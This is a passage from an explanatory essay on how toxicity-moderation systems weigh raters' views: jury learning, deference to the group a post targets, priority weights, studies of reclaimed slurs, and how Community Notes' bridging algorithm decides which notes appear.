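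With five seats, the expected vote for removal is just over half. But only 39% of such juries have a majority for removal and 26% are tied, so the median jury splits six to six and the post stays. Predicting scores on a scale would mostly avoid ties, since the average of twelve scores rarely falls exactly on the cutoff.

### How few seats would change the verdict

Gordon and colleagues also describe a search for the smallest change of seats that would reverse a decision, which they call a counterfactual jury. Let p_k be the number of seats that group k has now, p*_k its number in the alternative jury, and s_k the group's predicted score. If the current verdict is "not toxic", the program looks for whole numbers p*_k, none of them negative, that

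minimise Σ (p_k − p*_k)²

subject to Σ p*_k = 12 and (Σ p*_k × s_k) / 12 > 1.

The first constraint keeps the jury at twelve members, and the second requires the new jury's average to exceed the cutoff, here 1 on the toxicity scale. The program squares the differences, so taking two seats from one group counts as a larger change than taking one seat from each of two groups.

On post A, the scores are 0.8 for G and 0.3 for everyone else, and the cutoff is 0.5. Starting from four seats for G, the search returns five, because (5 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.3) / 12 = 0.508. One seat moves to G from the other raters, so the quantity being minimised is 1² + 1² = 2. In the table, however, five seats produce a tie, and the verdict changes only at six. The search uses group averages, whereas the verdict comes from sampled juries, and in a close case with yes-or-no votes the two can differ by one seat.

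Someone whose post was removed could still learn a lot from the search. If moving one seat would have saved the post, the verdict depended on a fine judgement about the jury's composition. The person has little reason to complain about who was on the jury if no exchange of seats would have saved it, just as no exchange between G and the others would remove post C.

### What a quota does to equal votes

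A jury quota violates anonymity, the condition in May's theorem that two people can exchange votes without affecting the result. When G, a tenth of the population, fills six of the twelve seats, each of its members has nine times the influence of anyone outside G. With four seats, the ratio is 4.5. The ratio must be at least 6 for the expected vote on post A to reach half.

A jury with a fixed composition is still neutral, except in its rule about ties. It treats removing a post and keeping it alike, so the same six seats that get post A removed also keep post B up.

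The platform still has to justify counting a member of G nine times as much as another user rather than 4.5 times as much, and jury learning provides no basis for choosing between the two. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford AI researchers develop new algorithm for more inclusive content moderation* (2022) reports that the team hoped to develop an ethical framework for choosing jury compositions and to deploy the system on sites such as Reddit and Discord.

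### What moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of Discord, Reddit or Twitch communities to see what juries they would choose, because they thought moderators were the most likely to use the system directly. Each received $40 for a survey about an imaginary platform that planned to automate much of its moderation. They each read one of five sets of sample comments, then filled twelve jury seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers analysed 16 juries, excluding two from participants who had used "Other" to mean "anyone" rather than people who describe themselves that way.

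Non-White raters made up 26% of the dataset, but their share of those juries was 2.9 times as high, or about nine of the twelve seats. The share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times their share of the dataset, which therefore can have been no more than about 3%. Moderators kept the proportions of liberals and conservatives roughly the same as in the dataset.

When asked about their approach, 13 of the 16 mentioned diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten said they had prioritised groups targeted in the sample comments. To explain why some groups got more of a voice, seven cited relevant experience or knowledge, six a history of harm or marginalisation, and four whether the sample comments targeted the group. Three considered whether a group would recognise as toxic what other groups find toxic, which means they chose jurors partly by how they expected them to vote.

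The researchers then ran the juries through the model and compared the results with an ordinary classifier's. On average, 13.6% of classifications changed between "toxic" and "not toxic". Changes were more common on disputed comments. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments whose classification changed, and 37.2% of the time about the others.

The new composition may not account for all of that 13.6%. The comparison also changed the kind of model, and the jury model predicts average scores more accurately even without any reallocation of seats (its average error was 0.27 points, against 0.41). Running a jury with the dataset's own composition through the same model would have separated the two effects. The 13.6% figure also uses the "slightly toxic" cutoff, so a platform can't use it to work out how many posts it would newly remove or restore.

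The sample limits what the study can show about moderators generally. All 18 moderators were under 35, 12 were White, and 17 moderated on Discord. They also designed their juries for a platform with no real users to answer to, before the researchers calculated any verdicts. A moderator who saw her jury remove a popular post might have chosen different jurors.

The survey also measured perceived legitimacy, people's willingness to accept a decision-maker's authority even when they disagree with the decision. The paper's supplement covers those answers and a repeat of the study with ordinary platform users. In a study described in a Stanford HAI policy brief, participants considered algorithms the most impartial moderators but gave them less legitimacy than panels of experts. Such results from other kinds of moderation may not carry over to a predicted jury, because it is partly an algorithm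 and partly a panel.

### The composer's bias

A platform that is open about how it chooses jurors can still choose them unfairly. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a practitioner could exclude a relevant group, deliberately or not, and that racist jurors would produce a racist classifier. They want platforms to publish their jury compositions and provide a public version of the tool so that anyone can try other juries. They compare the discussions that could follow to a *Batson* challenge, in which one side in an American court case objects that the other has removed jurors on forbidden grounds.

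Publication would make a biased jury easier to criticise, but the tool also lets a platform try hundreds of compositions on the posts it cares about and keep the one that gives the verdicts it wants. Someone composing a predicted jury starts with a prediction for every possible juror, while trial lawyers have much less information. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (Murthy and Carlson, 2026) tested professional jury consultants against machine-learning models, using questionnaires from mock jurors in a wrongful-termination case. The models predicted the jurors' leanings significantly better than the consultants did from the same information.

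In a courtroom, opposing sides can each strike jurors, and their strikes may partly cancel out. *Adversarial Selection* (2026) cites evidence that the jury pool's make-up affects the chance of conviction and that lawyers adapt to it when deciding whom to strike. *Selecting Proportional Juries* (2026) discusses an alternative in which each side chooses jurors it wants instead of striking those it doesn't. A platform could similarly let representatives of G fill some seats and representatives of other users fill the rest. Jury learning allows this, but it works just as well with a single composer.

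Another way to restrain the composer is to take away the choice. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) describes a method that duplicates labels from under-represented groups of raters until the training data match a target population. A platform that used it could not favour a group by giving it extra seats, but it also could not use extra seats to protect a minority. For posts A and B, matching the population gives G a weight of 10%, which brings back the verdicts that most of G objects to.

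A platform might also use the jury to avoid blame. Gordon and colleagues warn of this and insist that an organisation remains responsible for its classifier's decisions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), which is mainly about the raters whose judgements train language models, connects a similar risk to "agency laundering", a term from earlier work. In this case, a developer claims to have followed independent raters while keeping much of the control, so that responsibility seems to pass to the raters.

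Coyne places jury learning among the methods that treat raters as having authority of their own, because it gives weight to who they are. He also argues that raters can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population. The moderators' juries were neither, because the model drew individuals at random only within quotas that the moderators had set to make the juries diverse. A platform can defend such a jury as better informed about abuse, but it would have trouble claiming that the public had decided.

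### Who can have a seat

Whoever composes a jury can choose only from people whom the dataset contains and describes. In the moderator study, the researchers had to drop an average of 4% of the requested kinds of juror because the dataset had too few people with the combinations of traits that moderators wanted. Collecting more data would help, but some groups are hard to recruit. *ModelCitizens* (2025), a dataset about toxicity towards particular groups, covers eight of the 13 groups in an earlier dataset. Its creators chose groups that were likely to face abuse in North America and well represented among the workers on Prolific, a recruitment site. Groups with too few workers on Prolific are missing from any jury built on this data.

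The recorded categories may also miss what shaped raters' answers. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) reports a study in which raters reflected on how their social position and experiences had influenced their answers. They described combinations of identities, doubts and changes of perspective that fixed demographic fields did not capture. Gordon and colleagues suggest that a platform could choose individuals directly from their descriptions of themselves, or use software to find clusters of opinion without demographic labels. Choosing individuals gives the composer still more freedom to pick people for their expected votes.

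A category can also be a poor guide to how its members read a given post. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) compares several ways of using raters' characteristics, including learned demographic embeddings like those in jury learning. One of its prompts has a language model estimate how many people in a broad pool would find a post offensive, then judge whether the rater's group would find it more offensive, less offensive or about the same. The instructions make "about the same" the expected answer unless the group reads the post differently. Someone composing a jury could use a similar check before reserving seats for a group, since a quota has no effect when the group agrees with everyone else.

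When few members of a group are available, the same people may also speak for it again and again. *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society CCC Workshop Report* (2024) describes this as tokenism, where researchers repeatedly turn to a handful of community representatives, whose views may be closer to the researchers' own than to the community's. Jury learning reduces part of the problem by showing how much members of a group differ. But it could increase the reliance on a few people, because a program can seat the same 54 people on millions of juries without asking any of them for more time.

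### Jurors who never meet or agree to serve

Predicted jurors do not talk to each other. Gordon and colleagues say they took only a group of people who vote and some process for selecting them from real juries. Real jurors can explain a slur's history to someone who has never heard it, and a member of G on post A's jury might persuade others to change their votes. The calculation for post A rules this out by holding everyone else at 30%. If conversation raised that figure to 40%, four seats for G would be enough for an expected vote of 53%.

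Discussion can also make juries less reliable. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, cite earlier research suggesting that the influence of early remarks can grow as discussion continues, leading the same jury to different decisions on similar cases. Predicted jurors can't influence each other this way. A platform that values consistency might accept that they also can't persuade each other, particularly for the many posts that no human jury would have time to discuss.

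Language models could in principle simulate the discussion as well. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) raises the possibility of "generative juries", but warns that a model asked to play a typical member of a group may fall back on stereotypes. It also raises ethical concerns about speaking for marginalised people. Jury learning is less prone to stereotyping because each prediction draws on a real person's own labels. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) tests language models as jurors in controversial criminal cases and finds that ideology and affinity with the defendant can drive their decisions. The test doesn't include deliberation, so it can't show whether simulated discussion would correct those tendencies.

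The raters in the Kumar dataset could not have consented to serve on juries, because they scored the comments before jury learning was published. They also can't withdraw a vote that a model predicts for them, or correct it if they have changed their minds. Gordon and colleagues note that a useful jury may require private facts about raters, such as their sexual orientation, which an attacker might recover, and they recommend warning future raters of this risk. A platform could ask for consent to jury service at the same time, although raters who refused would be missing from the pool.

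Human raters could also judge the posts where group membership matters most. *STAR* (2024), a method for finding faults in chatbots, aims to send conversations that may harm a particular group to raters who belong to it. If the raters disagree about whether the chatbot broke a rule, another person may read their explanations before giving an opinion. This takes far more labour than a prediction, but the raters know what question they are answering and can give their reasons.

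## Letting the affected group decide

A platform that gives group G half the seats on a jury has decided that G's judgements should count for more when a post is about G. Deference goes further by letting the target group's predicted judgement decide the outcome, or at least carry the most weight. The two arguments for deference are that members of the group may know more about the harm a post can do, and that they are the people who suffer it. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) gives both reasons in one sentence. These reasons usually favour the same people, but they rest on different facts and can lead to different rules.

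### Knowing about the harm and bearing it

The argument from knowledge comes from standpoint theory, a body of feminist philosophy about how people's social position affects what they can learn. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) applies the theory to machine learning and discusses the "epistemic advantage thesis", which holds that marginalised people are better placed to understand some things, at least in some contexts. Someone who has heard a coded insult all her life will recognise it in a post that looks harmless to her neighbours. People who benefit from the way things are have less occasion to learn this, and may have blind spots.

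The thesis holds that whether a group's members have an advantage over outsiders depends on the subject, and researchers can test this. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite support from biomedical and social research. Belonging to a group makes a person more likely to acquire a standpoint, but she also has to engage actively with the issues. A dataset that records only her race or religion doesn't show whether she has.

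According to the argument from stake, if post A hurts members of G and removing it would do other users little harm, then G's wishes should weigh more, even if everyone understands the post equally well. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga distinguish such political reasons, which include justice and opposition to domination, from the epistemic one. They also object to making marginalised people justify their presence by proving that it improves results. A platform that deferred to G only because its members were more accurate would put them in that position, and would have to stop deferring if outsiders became equally accurate.

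Even in ordinary cases, the two arguments can support giving the decision to different people. A moderator from outside G who has spent ten years reading hate forums knows a great deal about the harm but doesn't bear it. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study of gang-related tweets in which experts who knew the community's language made better-informed judgements than raters who didn't. Meanwhile, a teenager in G may never have come across a phrase that other readers understand as a call to shun people like her. She bears the harm without recognising it, so a poll of people like her would miss it.

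A platform would also have to act differently depending on whether it gives G extra weight because of its members' knowledge or because of their stake. A note beside the post explaining a slur's history may teach outsiders enough to judge it, which weakens the argument from knowledge. The argument from stake still holds, because the note doesn't change who is harmed. A platform that wants knowledge may need to consult only a few well-informed people, but a rule based on stake has to include everyone the post affects, or a fair sample of them.

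### Predicting the target group and then its ratings

To defer automatically, a program must work out whom a post is about and how those people would judge it. Fleisig and colleagues trained a separate model for each task. (Eve Fleisig also led the work on *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*.)

One model, a version of the language model RoBERTa trained on the Kumar dataset, predicts the score that a given rater would give a comment. Its input is a description of the rater in plain sentences, followed by the comment. The description covers her demographic details and survey answers, such as whether toxic comments have ever targeted her personally. The researchers used sentences instead of numerical codes because a language model has already learned associations with such phrases from ordinary text.

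The other model names the groups that the comment might harm. It is a version of GPT-2, an early text generator, that the researchers trained further on Social Bias Frames, a dataset of posts with notes on whom each one demeans. The model generates the names as free text because there are too many groups for a fixed list. A program then converts variants such as "Latinx folks" to a standard name and looks for that name in the descriptions of the raters. The first model predicts a score for each rater who matches.

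Fleisig and colleagues point out that a person composing a jury may fail to recognise whom a post targets, or may choose jurors who confirm her own opinion. Their design avoids both problems by always consulting members of the target group, so nobody has to compose a jury. That makes it less open to manipulation than jury learning, but the decision to consult them is built into the software, where a moderator may never think to question it.

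The model predicts scores, with an average error of 0.59 points for the target group's mean rating. The researchers suggest using these scores to flag posts on which the target group and the majority disagree, for a human moderator to review. They warn that predictions can't replace the people concerned, and would rather use the model to find posts on which a community should be asked for more ratings or make the decision itself.

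Deferring to the affected group requires more personal information than predicting ratings does. The researchers found that three facts about a rater (her race, the kinds of social media she uses and whether she thinks toxic posts are a problem) predicted her scores about as well as her full demographic details. A platform could therefore predict ratings quite well without asking about anyone's sexual orientation. But it could not then be certain which raters were gay, and it would need their ratings to judge a post about gay people.

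### Who sets the priority weights

Full deference to the affected group leaves out everyone else's opinion, and a platform may want to defer only partly. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) describes a model that allows this. It predicts how each group of raters would judge a post about a given target group, then combines the predictions using weights that someone has chosen.

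The model represents a post x, a rater group a and a target group t by lists of numbers, and adds them together:

z = h(x) + W_a e_a + W_t e_t

Here h(x) represents the text, e_a and e_t are lists of numbers that the model learns for the rater group and the target group, and W_a and W_t convert those lists to the same length as h(x). Each group has its own output layer, which takes z and produces scores for "toxic" and "not toxic". The model adds the two layers' scores for each label and turns the totals into probabilities. Because the rater group's layer takes z, which includes the target group, the model can learn that Black raters respond differently to posts about Black people than to posts about Asian people.

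The design adds the parts together because data is scarce. With 20 rater groups and 20 target groups there are 400 pairings, and many would have hardly any examples to learn from. The additive design needs only 40 group modules, and every label from a Black rater helps train the same module, whichever group the post is about.

The priority weight π(a, t) is the influence of rater group a on posts about target group t. For each target group, the weights add up to 1. The system chooses the label y with the largest value of

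Σ_a π(a, t) × P(y | x, a, t),

where P(y | x, a, t) is the predicted probability that a rater from group a would choose that label. The weights have no part in training, so anyone running the system can change them without building a new model.

Gupta and colleagues say the weights may follow a platform's policies, the goals of an application, or a normative choice about whose perspective should guide the result. They leave this choice to "practitioners", meaning whoever uses the model, and recommend that they draw on knowledge of the field and involve the people affected. They also consider it essential to disclose the weights, because a practitioner could just as easily use them to favour a group that is already privileged.

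If G and everyone else are the only two rater groups for posts A and B, the weight given to G determines both verdicts.

| Weight on G | Post A: weighted share for removal | Verdict | Post B: weighted share for removal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (its share of the population) | 35% | Keep | 56% | Remove |
| 0.30 | 45% | Keep | 48% | Keep |
| 0.50 (equal weight for each group) | 55% | Remove | 40% | Keep |
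| 1.00 (full deference) | 80% | Remove | 20% | Keep |

G needs a weight above 0.25 to keep post B up and above 0.40 to take post A down. Between those figures, the group can protect its own use of the slur but can't remove the post that most of its members object to. This follows from the invented numbers, in which outsiders are more evenly divided over B than over A. Still, a platform that chose a moderate weight as a compromise might be surprised that it changed only one kind of decision.

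Gupta and colleagues list equal weight for every rater group as one option, which they call "pluralistic weighting". It is less neutral than it sounds, because when G makes up a tenth of the population, each member gets nine times the influence of an outsider, just as if G held six seats on a jury of twelve.

### How well the weighted model predicted the group

Gupta and colleagues tested only full deference. In all their reported results, raters from the targeted group have a weight of 1 and the others have 0, so the results provide no evidence about moderate weights. The main test used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus of YouTube, Twitter and Reddit posts, in which raters recorded which groups each post was about. The researchers kept four racial groups: Asian, Black, Latinx and White.

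They scored the models by F1, which rewards catching posts that raters called toxic and penalises false alarms. The best version of their model averaged 0.65 across the groups, compared with 0.55 for a model that received the rater's group as extra text, as in Fleisig and colleagues' work, and 0.49 for one that ignored the rater's group. The best version learned from every individual label. Replacing those with a single consolidated label per group for each post lowered the score slightly, to 0.64.

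The comparison may be unfair to the older method. Gupta and colleagues describe their version of it as adding only the rater's demographic group to the text, but Fleisig and colleagues found that survey answers improved predictions as much as demographic details did, and that using both worked best. The new model's advantage might be smaller on a dataset that includes survey answers.

The data also contain few judgements by minority raters of posts about their own group, which are the cases that make deference attractive. Raters judged posts about their own racial group 11,438 times, and 7,825 of these judgements (68%) were by White raters. Asian raters judged posts about Asian people only 621 times, and the test set would have included about a fifth of those. Averaging over groups keeps the White cases from dominating the score, but it doesn't make the Asian estimate more precise. The model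 caught 70% of the toxic posts for the Black group and only 53% for the Asian group. This 17-point gap was smaller than the gaps of 23 and 29 points for the two older models, but a platform using the model to defer to Asian users would still miss nearly half of what they found toxic.

### When the group would keep the post

When members of the affected group disagreed with outsiders in *ModelCitizens*, the largest comparison here, the group was more often the more tolerant side. Deferring to it would therefore keep more posts than it removed, although people often expect deference to remove more. The dataset contains 6,822 posts, each about one of eight groups, and about 40,000 ratings. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated how toxic each post would be to that group on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted scores above 3 as toxic.

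The in-group and out-group labels differed on 27.5% of the posts. Panels of three are unreliable, so chance alone could produce that much disagreement. If everyone belonged to a single population, 30% of which would call a given post toxic, two random panels of three would reach different majority verdicts about 34% of the time. But chance disagreements should fall equally in both directions, and out-group raters saw harm where the in-group saw none more often than the reverse.

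Outsiders were more likely to overestimate harm than to miss it in posts about women, Jewish people, LGBTQ+ people and, less clearly, Black people. The researchers suggest this is because Americans have become more sensitive on behalf of these groups. The two kinds of disagreement were closer to balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, while outsiders more often missed harm in posts about Asian people. A platform that deferred to every group would therefore loosen its moderation for some groups and tighten it for others.

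Most outsiders would remove post B, while most of G would keep it. The reverse is true of post A. Suppose the two groups disagree about 100 posts, 60 like B and 40 like A. A platform that switches from following outsiders to following G will restore 60 posts and remove 40. It will then do what most of G wants on all 100, and will have 20 more posts than before.

These findings come from machine-generated statements about minorities in the Toxigen collection. For 4,302 of them, a language model also wrote an earlier comment and a reply. With this added conversation, outsiders missed harm more often on average, although they still overestimated it more often than they missed it. Real users may write differently, and the raters judged toxicity, not whether a post should be removed.

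Deferring to the in-group also made little difference when the researchers trained classifiers. They trained the same language model on in-group labels, on out-group labels and on the majority label across both groups, then tested each version against in-group labels. The version trained on in-group labels was right 75.2% of the time, the majority version 74.9% and the out-group version 72.3%. The difference between the first two is about two posts in a test set of 669.

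### Groups that disagree about their own words

Post B assumes that 80% of G would keep a reclaimed slur. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement when they asked people from three communities about real examples. LGBTQ+ raters judged texts containing the f-word (here an anti-gay slur), Black raters judged texts with the n-word, and women judged texts with the b-word. There were 100 texts for each slur. Raters answered up to seven questions about each text, including whether the slur was derogatory, whom it was aimed at, and whether they would want a moderation model to report the text as hate speech.

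The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Across all the questions, alpha was 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Raters answered the reporting question twice, first assuming that the author belonged to the group and then that the author did not.

| Raters and slur | All questions | Report, if the author is in the group | Report, if the author is outside it |
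|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ people, f-word | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Black people, n-word | 0.06 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| Women, b-word | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Alpha can be low even when raters mostly agree. If every rater independently says "report" for 95% of texts, any two of them will give the same answer about 90% of the time, yet alpha will be close to 0, because chance alone predicts that much agreement. This may explain the −0.06. Both people interviewed about the n-word thought that only Black people should use it, and if most raters felt the same way, they would have reported nearly everything by an outside author. It less easily explains the low figures for authors inside the group, where opinion about the word is less settled.

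Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One rater took a tweet about women wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense. In British slang the f-word can mean a cigarette, and some of the b-word texts were about dogs. In interviews, members of the same community also differed in outlook. One trans participant did not use the f-word as a reclaimed term because they felt it belonged to gay men who aren't trans. They saw many "in-group" uses of the word as coming from outsiders.

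The study included only 21 completed rating tasks, with six or nine people for each slur. Groups that small can reveal disagreement within a community but are too small to show how the community as a whole divides. The sample is also unusual, because the researchers recruited participants through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three networks for people who work in artificial intelligence. Chance and colleagues say they do not claim that the findings generalise. They also chose texts that an automated classifier had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic, so participants saw a different mix from that in an ordinary feed.

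Agreement was higher in *ModelCitizens*, where alpha was 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people, 0.32 for posts about Black people and 0.47 for posts about women. Those figures pool in-group and out-group raters, so they don't measure how far members of a group agree with one another. The posts and questions also differed. Reclaimed slurs are probably among the hardest cases for any group to agree on, and deferring to the group may work better for posts that simply insult people.

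When a group is divided, deferring to it means deferring to its majority. If 55% of G wanted a post removed and 70% of everyone else wanted it kept, deference would remove the post against the wishes of 67.5% of the population, including nearly half of G. The argument from knowledge is weak here, since people with the relevant experience have reached opposite conclusions. The argument from stake is also harder to apply, because some members would suffer from seeing the slur and others from losing a word they use among friends.

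A platform could respond by deferring to the group only when its members largely agree, for instance when at least two-thirds are on the same side. Posts A and B would both pass that test. Fleisig and colleagues predict the variance of ratings within the target group for a related purpose, and suggest taking particular care with texts that divide its members. The platform would still need another rule for the divided cases, which may include much of the reclaimed language that automated moderation handles worst.

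### Who gets to speak for the group

Even a united group of raters may not represent the people they stand in for. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory but objects to deferring to whichever member of a group happens to be present. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, he describes a journalist who offered to hand him a story because he is Black and she isn't. The story was about people in a poor neighbourhood, and neither he nor the journalist had lived in one. He was a professor, and the advantages that had made his life different from those people's lives had also put him in a position to be offered their story.

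Táíwò argues that schools, prisons, immigration rules and jobs all help determine who reaches an influential position, so the members of a marginalised group who get there tend to differ from the rest of the group. If others defer to them, the group's most advantaged members gain control of its agenda, which he calls "elite capture". He also thinks deference caricatures marginalised people and weakens relationships between people with a common purpose, according to Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022), the introduction to an interview with him.

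Recruitment for rating tasks is selective too. The slur study reached people connected with AI research, who are likely to be better educated than most members of their communities. *ModelCitizens* recruited English speakers in the United States who had signed up to Prolific. Recruitment is even more selective in some countries where, as Fleisig and colleagues point out, members of a persecuted group may put themselves in danger by telling a researcher that they belong to it.

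Part of the objection is weaker when the people consulted are raters. Workers who label comments for small payments are hardly an elite in the way professors are, and a platform can recruit hundreds of them instead of relying on one prominent voice. It can also compare its raters with the wider group by age, income or education, and give more weight to raters from underrepresented categories. Táíwò concedes that deference is often better than what came before, and that the person deferred to may well know more than the others in the room. His argument therefore gives a platform reason to recruit more widely but little reason to go back to majority rule.

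The second part of Táíwò's argument is harder to answer by better recruitment. He thinks that deference lets people hand over a responsibility they should share, and that it directs attention to who speaks instead of what needs to change. He prefers the approach taken in Flint, Michigan, where residents complained of foul-smelling tap water while a state agency insisted that it was safe. The residents worked with scientists who could test the water, distributed sampling kits and proved the agency wrong. A platform following this approach might involve members of G in writing its policy and investigating how its moderation fails them. If they only supply ratings, they can influence the verdict on a post but have no say in which questions the platform asks.

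### The author's stake

Anyone arguing from stake must also consider the author of a post, who has something to lose too. Gupta and colleagues name two parties that suffer from mistakes, a post's author and the communities it targets. They suggest that a later version of their model could include the author's demographic group as a third component.

Whether people want a reclaimed slur reported can depend on who wrote it. Raters in the slur study often changed their answer when they imagined a different author. Chance and colleagues also compared the share of raters who would report each text with Perspective's "identity attack" score for it. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if not. The gaps are only a rough measure of disagreement, because a reader can see an attack in a text without wanting it reported. Still, Perspective's scores were much closer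 to the raters' view of posts by authors who weren't Black. Black users who reclaim the word are therefore likely to have posts flagged that other Black people would leave up.

A platform could try to infer who the author is, but Chance and colleagues oppose this because it would support surveillance. If the author is unknown, a model can predict G's verdict on post B for an author in G and for one outside it, but somebody must choose which prediction to use by default. A wrong guess is again most likely to harm members of G, this time as authors.

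Having a stake in a post doesn't by itself entitle its author to a vote on it, since nearly all authors would vote to keep their own posts. An author's usual protections are a clear rule, notice of the decision and an appeal. A stake doesn't by itself entitle the target group to decide either. Members of a religious organisation, for example, have a large stake in a post that accuses its leaders of covering up abuse, and most of them might want it removed. If bearing the harm entitled them to decide, they could veto criticism that former members and the public have good reason to read.

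Defenders of deference can answer by limiting its scope. They might let the group judge whether a post demeans people for who they are, but exclude posts that criticise what an organisation or its leaders have done. The author also chose to publish the post, whereas its subjects did not choose to be written about. This is reasonable, but the limit has to come from the platform's policy, because a group that drew the line between abuse and criticism itself would regain its veto.

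### Posts whose target the program misreads

Automatic deference fails if the program picks the wrong group. Fleisig and colleagues tested their model for identifying the groups a comment targets on 100 hand-labelled comments. It named exactly the right groups for 58% of them and was at least partly right for 81%. When it missed a group, the comment was most often about race (33% of the misses) or religion (23%).

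Gupta and colleagues trained their own detector, which recognised 87% of the 24,051 cases in which the target was Black and assigned most of the rest, 2,638, to the White group. Of the 13,056 cases it identified as being about White people, 39% were really about someone else. Under full deference, White raters would have decided all 13,056. These counts cover the entire dataset, including posts the detector was trained on, so it may do worse on new ones. Replacing the recorded targets with detected ones lowered the toxicity model's average F1 score from 0.65 to 0.59.

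A mistake of this kind often does no more harm than majority rule would. If the program sends post A to a group of outsiders, 30% of them vote to remove it and it stays up. If it sends them post B, 60% vote to remove it and it comes down. Majority rule would have given the same results, though G still loses the benefit of deference on those posts. The outcome could be worse if the program picks people hostile to G. Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that raters with negative beliefs about a group are less likely to label attacks on it as hateful. A platform can reduce that risk by giving some weight to everyone else's votes, or by sending a post to a moderator when the detector is unsure.

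### Posts about two groups

Even a perfect detector would sometimes return more than one group. In the slur study, 25 of the 300 texts contained more than one of the three slurs, and one rater felt unable to judge texts that also referred to groups other than their own. A post may also set groups against each other, for example by claiming that members of one have attacked members of the other. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may struggle with such posts. When a text has several targets, they evaluate their model on all the members of those groups together.

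When a post concerns more than one group, pooling their members can bring back the problem that deference was supposed to solve, because the larger group can outvote the smaller one. Suppose a post concerns group H, which makes up 8% of a platform's users, and group K, which makes up 2%. 30% of H and 90% of K want it removed. If the platform pools their members, the share in favour of removal is (8 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.9) / 10 = 42%, and the post stays, although nearly everyone in K objects to it. If the platform gives each group equal weight instead, the share is 60% and the post comes down, against the wishes of most of H.

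The priority weights in Gupta and colleagues' formula don't settle this either, because they apply to one target group at a time. The system keeps the post if it fully defers to H as the target group, and removes it if it fully defers to K. Both groups can claim to know about the harm and to bear it. If the post insults H and endangers K, the argument from stake favours K, but someone outside the two groups would probably have to compare those harms.

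## Letting no single group prevail

When a post concerns two groups that want opposite things, a platform that defers to one overrules the other. Some designers prefer not to choose between them. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, acts only when people who usually disagree reach agreement. Venire, a research system for Reddit moderators, brings in a panel when one moderator's decision may not reflect the team's view. PRISM, an experimental filter, selects what each reader sees based on that reader's preferences. All three still depend on a rule that applies to everyone.

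### How Community Notes measures agreement

X, then called Twitter, launched Community Notes in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) reports that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted or piloted the approach. According to X's help page, a note appears publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. X's staff cannot edit the notes, and the company publishes the program's code and data so that outsiders can check the results.

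The algorithm, which *Community Notes by X* explains step by step, counts a rating of "not helpful" as 0, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "helpful" as 1. It models each rating as the sum of four terms:

rating ≈ μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

- μ, the general term, is the same for every rating.
- i_u, the rater term, is higher for contributors who rate generously.
- i_n, the note term, is higher for notes that people rate well whatever their viewpoint.
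- f_u × f_n is positive when the contributor's viewpoint matches the note's, and negative when the two clash.

The program infers each contributor's viewpoint from their ratings, placing people who like the same notes close together. X shows a note only if its note term passes a set value.

Suppose contributors belong to two camps, with viewpoints of +1 and −1, and the first camp supplies 90% of the ratings. The general term is 0.3, and nobody is unusually generous. One note averages 0.9 in the first camp and 0.1 in the second, while another averages 0.8 in both. The first note has the higher overall average (0.82 against 0.80), but its note term is only 0.2. The rest of its 0.9 in the first camp comes from the general term (0.3) and the match of viewpoints (0.4). The second note has a note term of 0.5. If the set value is 0.4, X shows only the second note, and the first camp can't change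 that by bringing in more people who think alike.

In this example, the note term is the midpoint between the two camps' averages, minus the general term. A high average in one camp can therefore make up for a lower one in the other, up to a limit that depends on the set value.

### How many notes appear, and how soon

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) covers 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024, of which X displayed 43,782 (10.0%). Later ratings removed 30.2% of the displayed notes, so about 7% of all notes appeared and stayed up. In somewhat later data, *Community Notes* (2025) reports that an average of 10.9% of notes appeared across the languages with more than 1,000 notes, and 5.8% in Polish. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) documents that the share of notes rated helpful has broadly fallen since May 2024.

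Contributors' limited time is part of the problem. Arora and colleagues found that X received 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%. The think tank R Street (2026) calculated that human-written notes took 908 ratings for each successful correction, compared with 304 for AI-written notes.

A low success rate doesn't show how often the camps disagree, because a note can also fail if it is poor or if few people rate it. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) attributes most failures among health notes to a lack of votes, with 87.9% never leaving the status "needs more ratings". But a note can also have that status because its ratings conflict, so the figure doesn't show how many notes lacked votes and how many divided raters.

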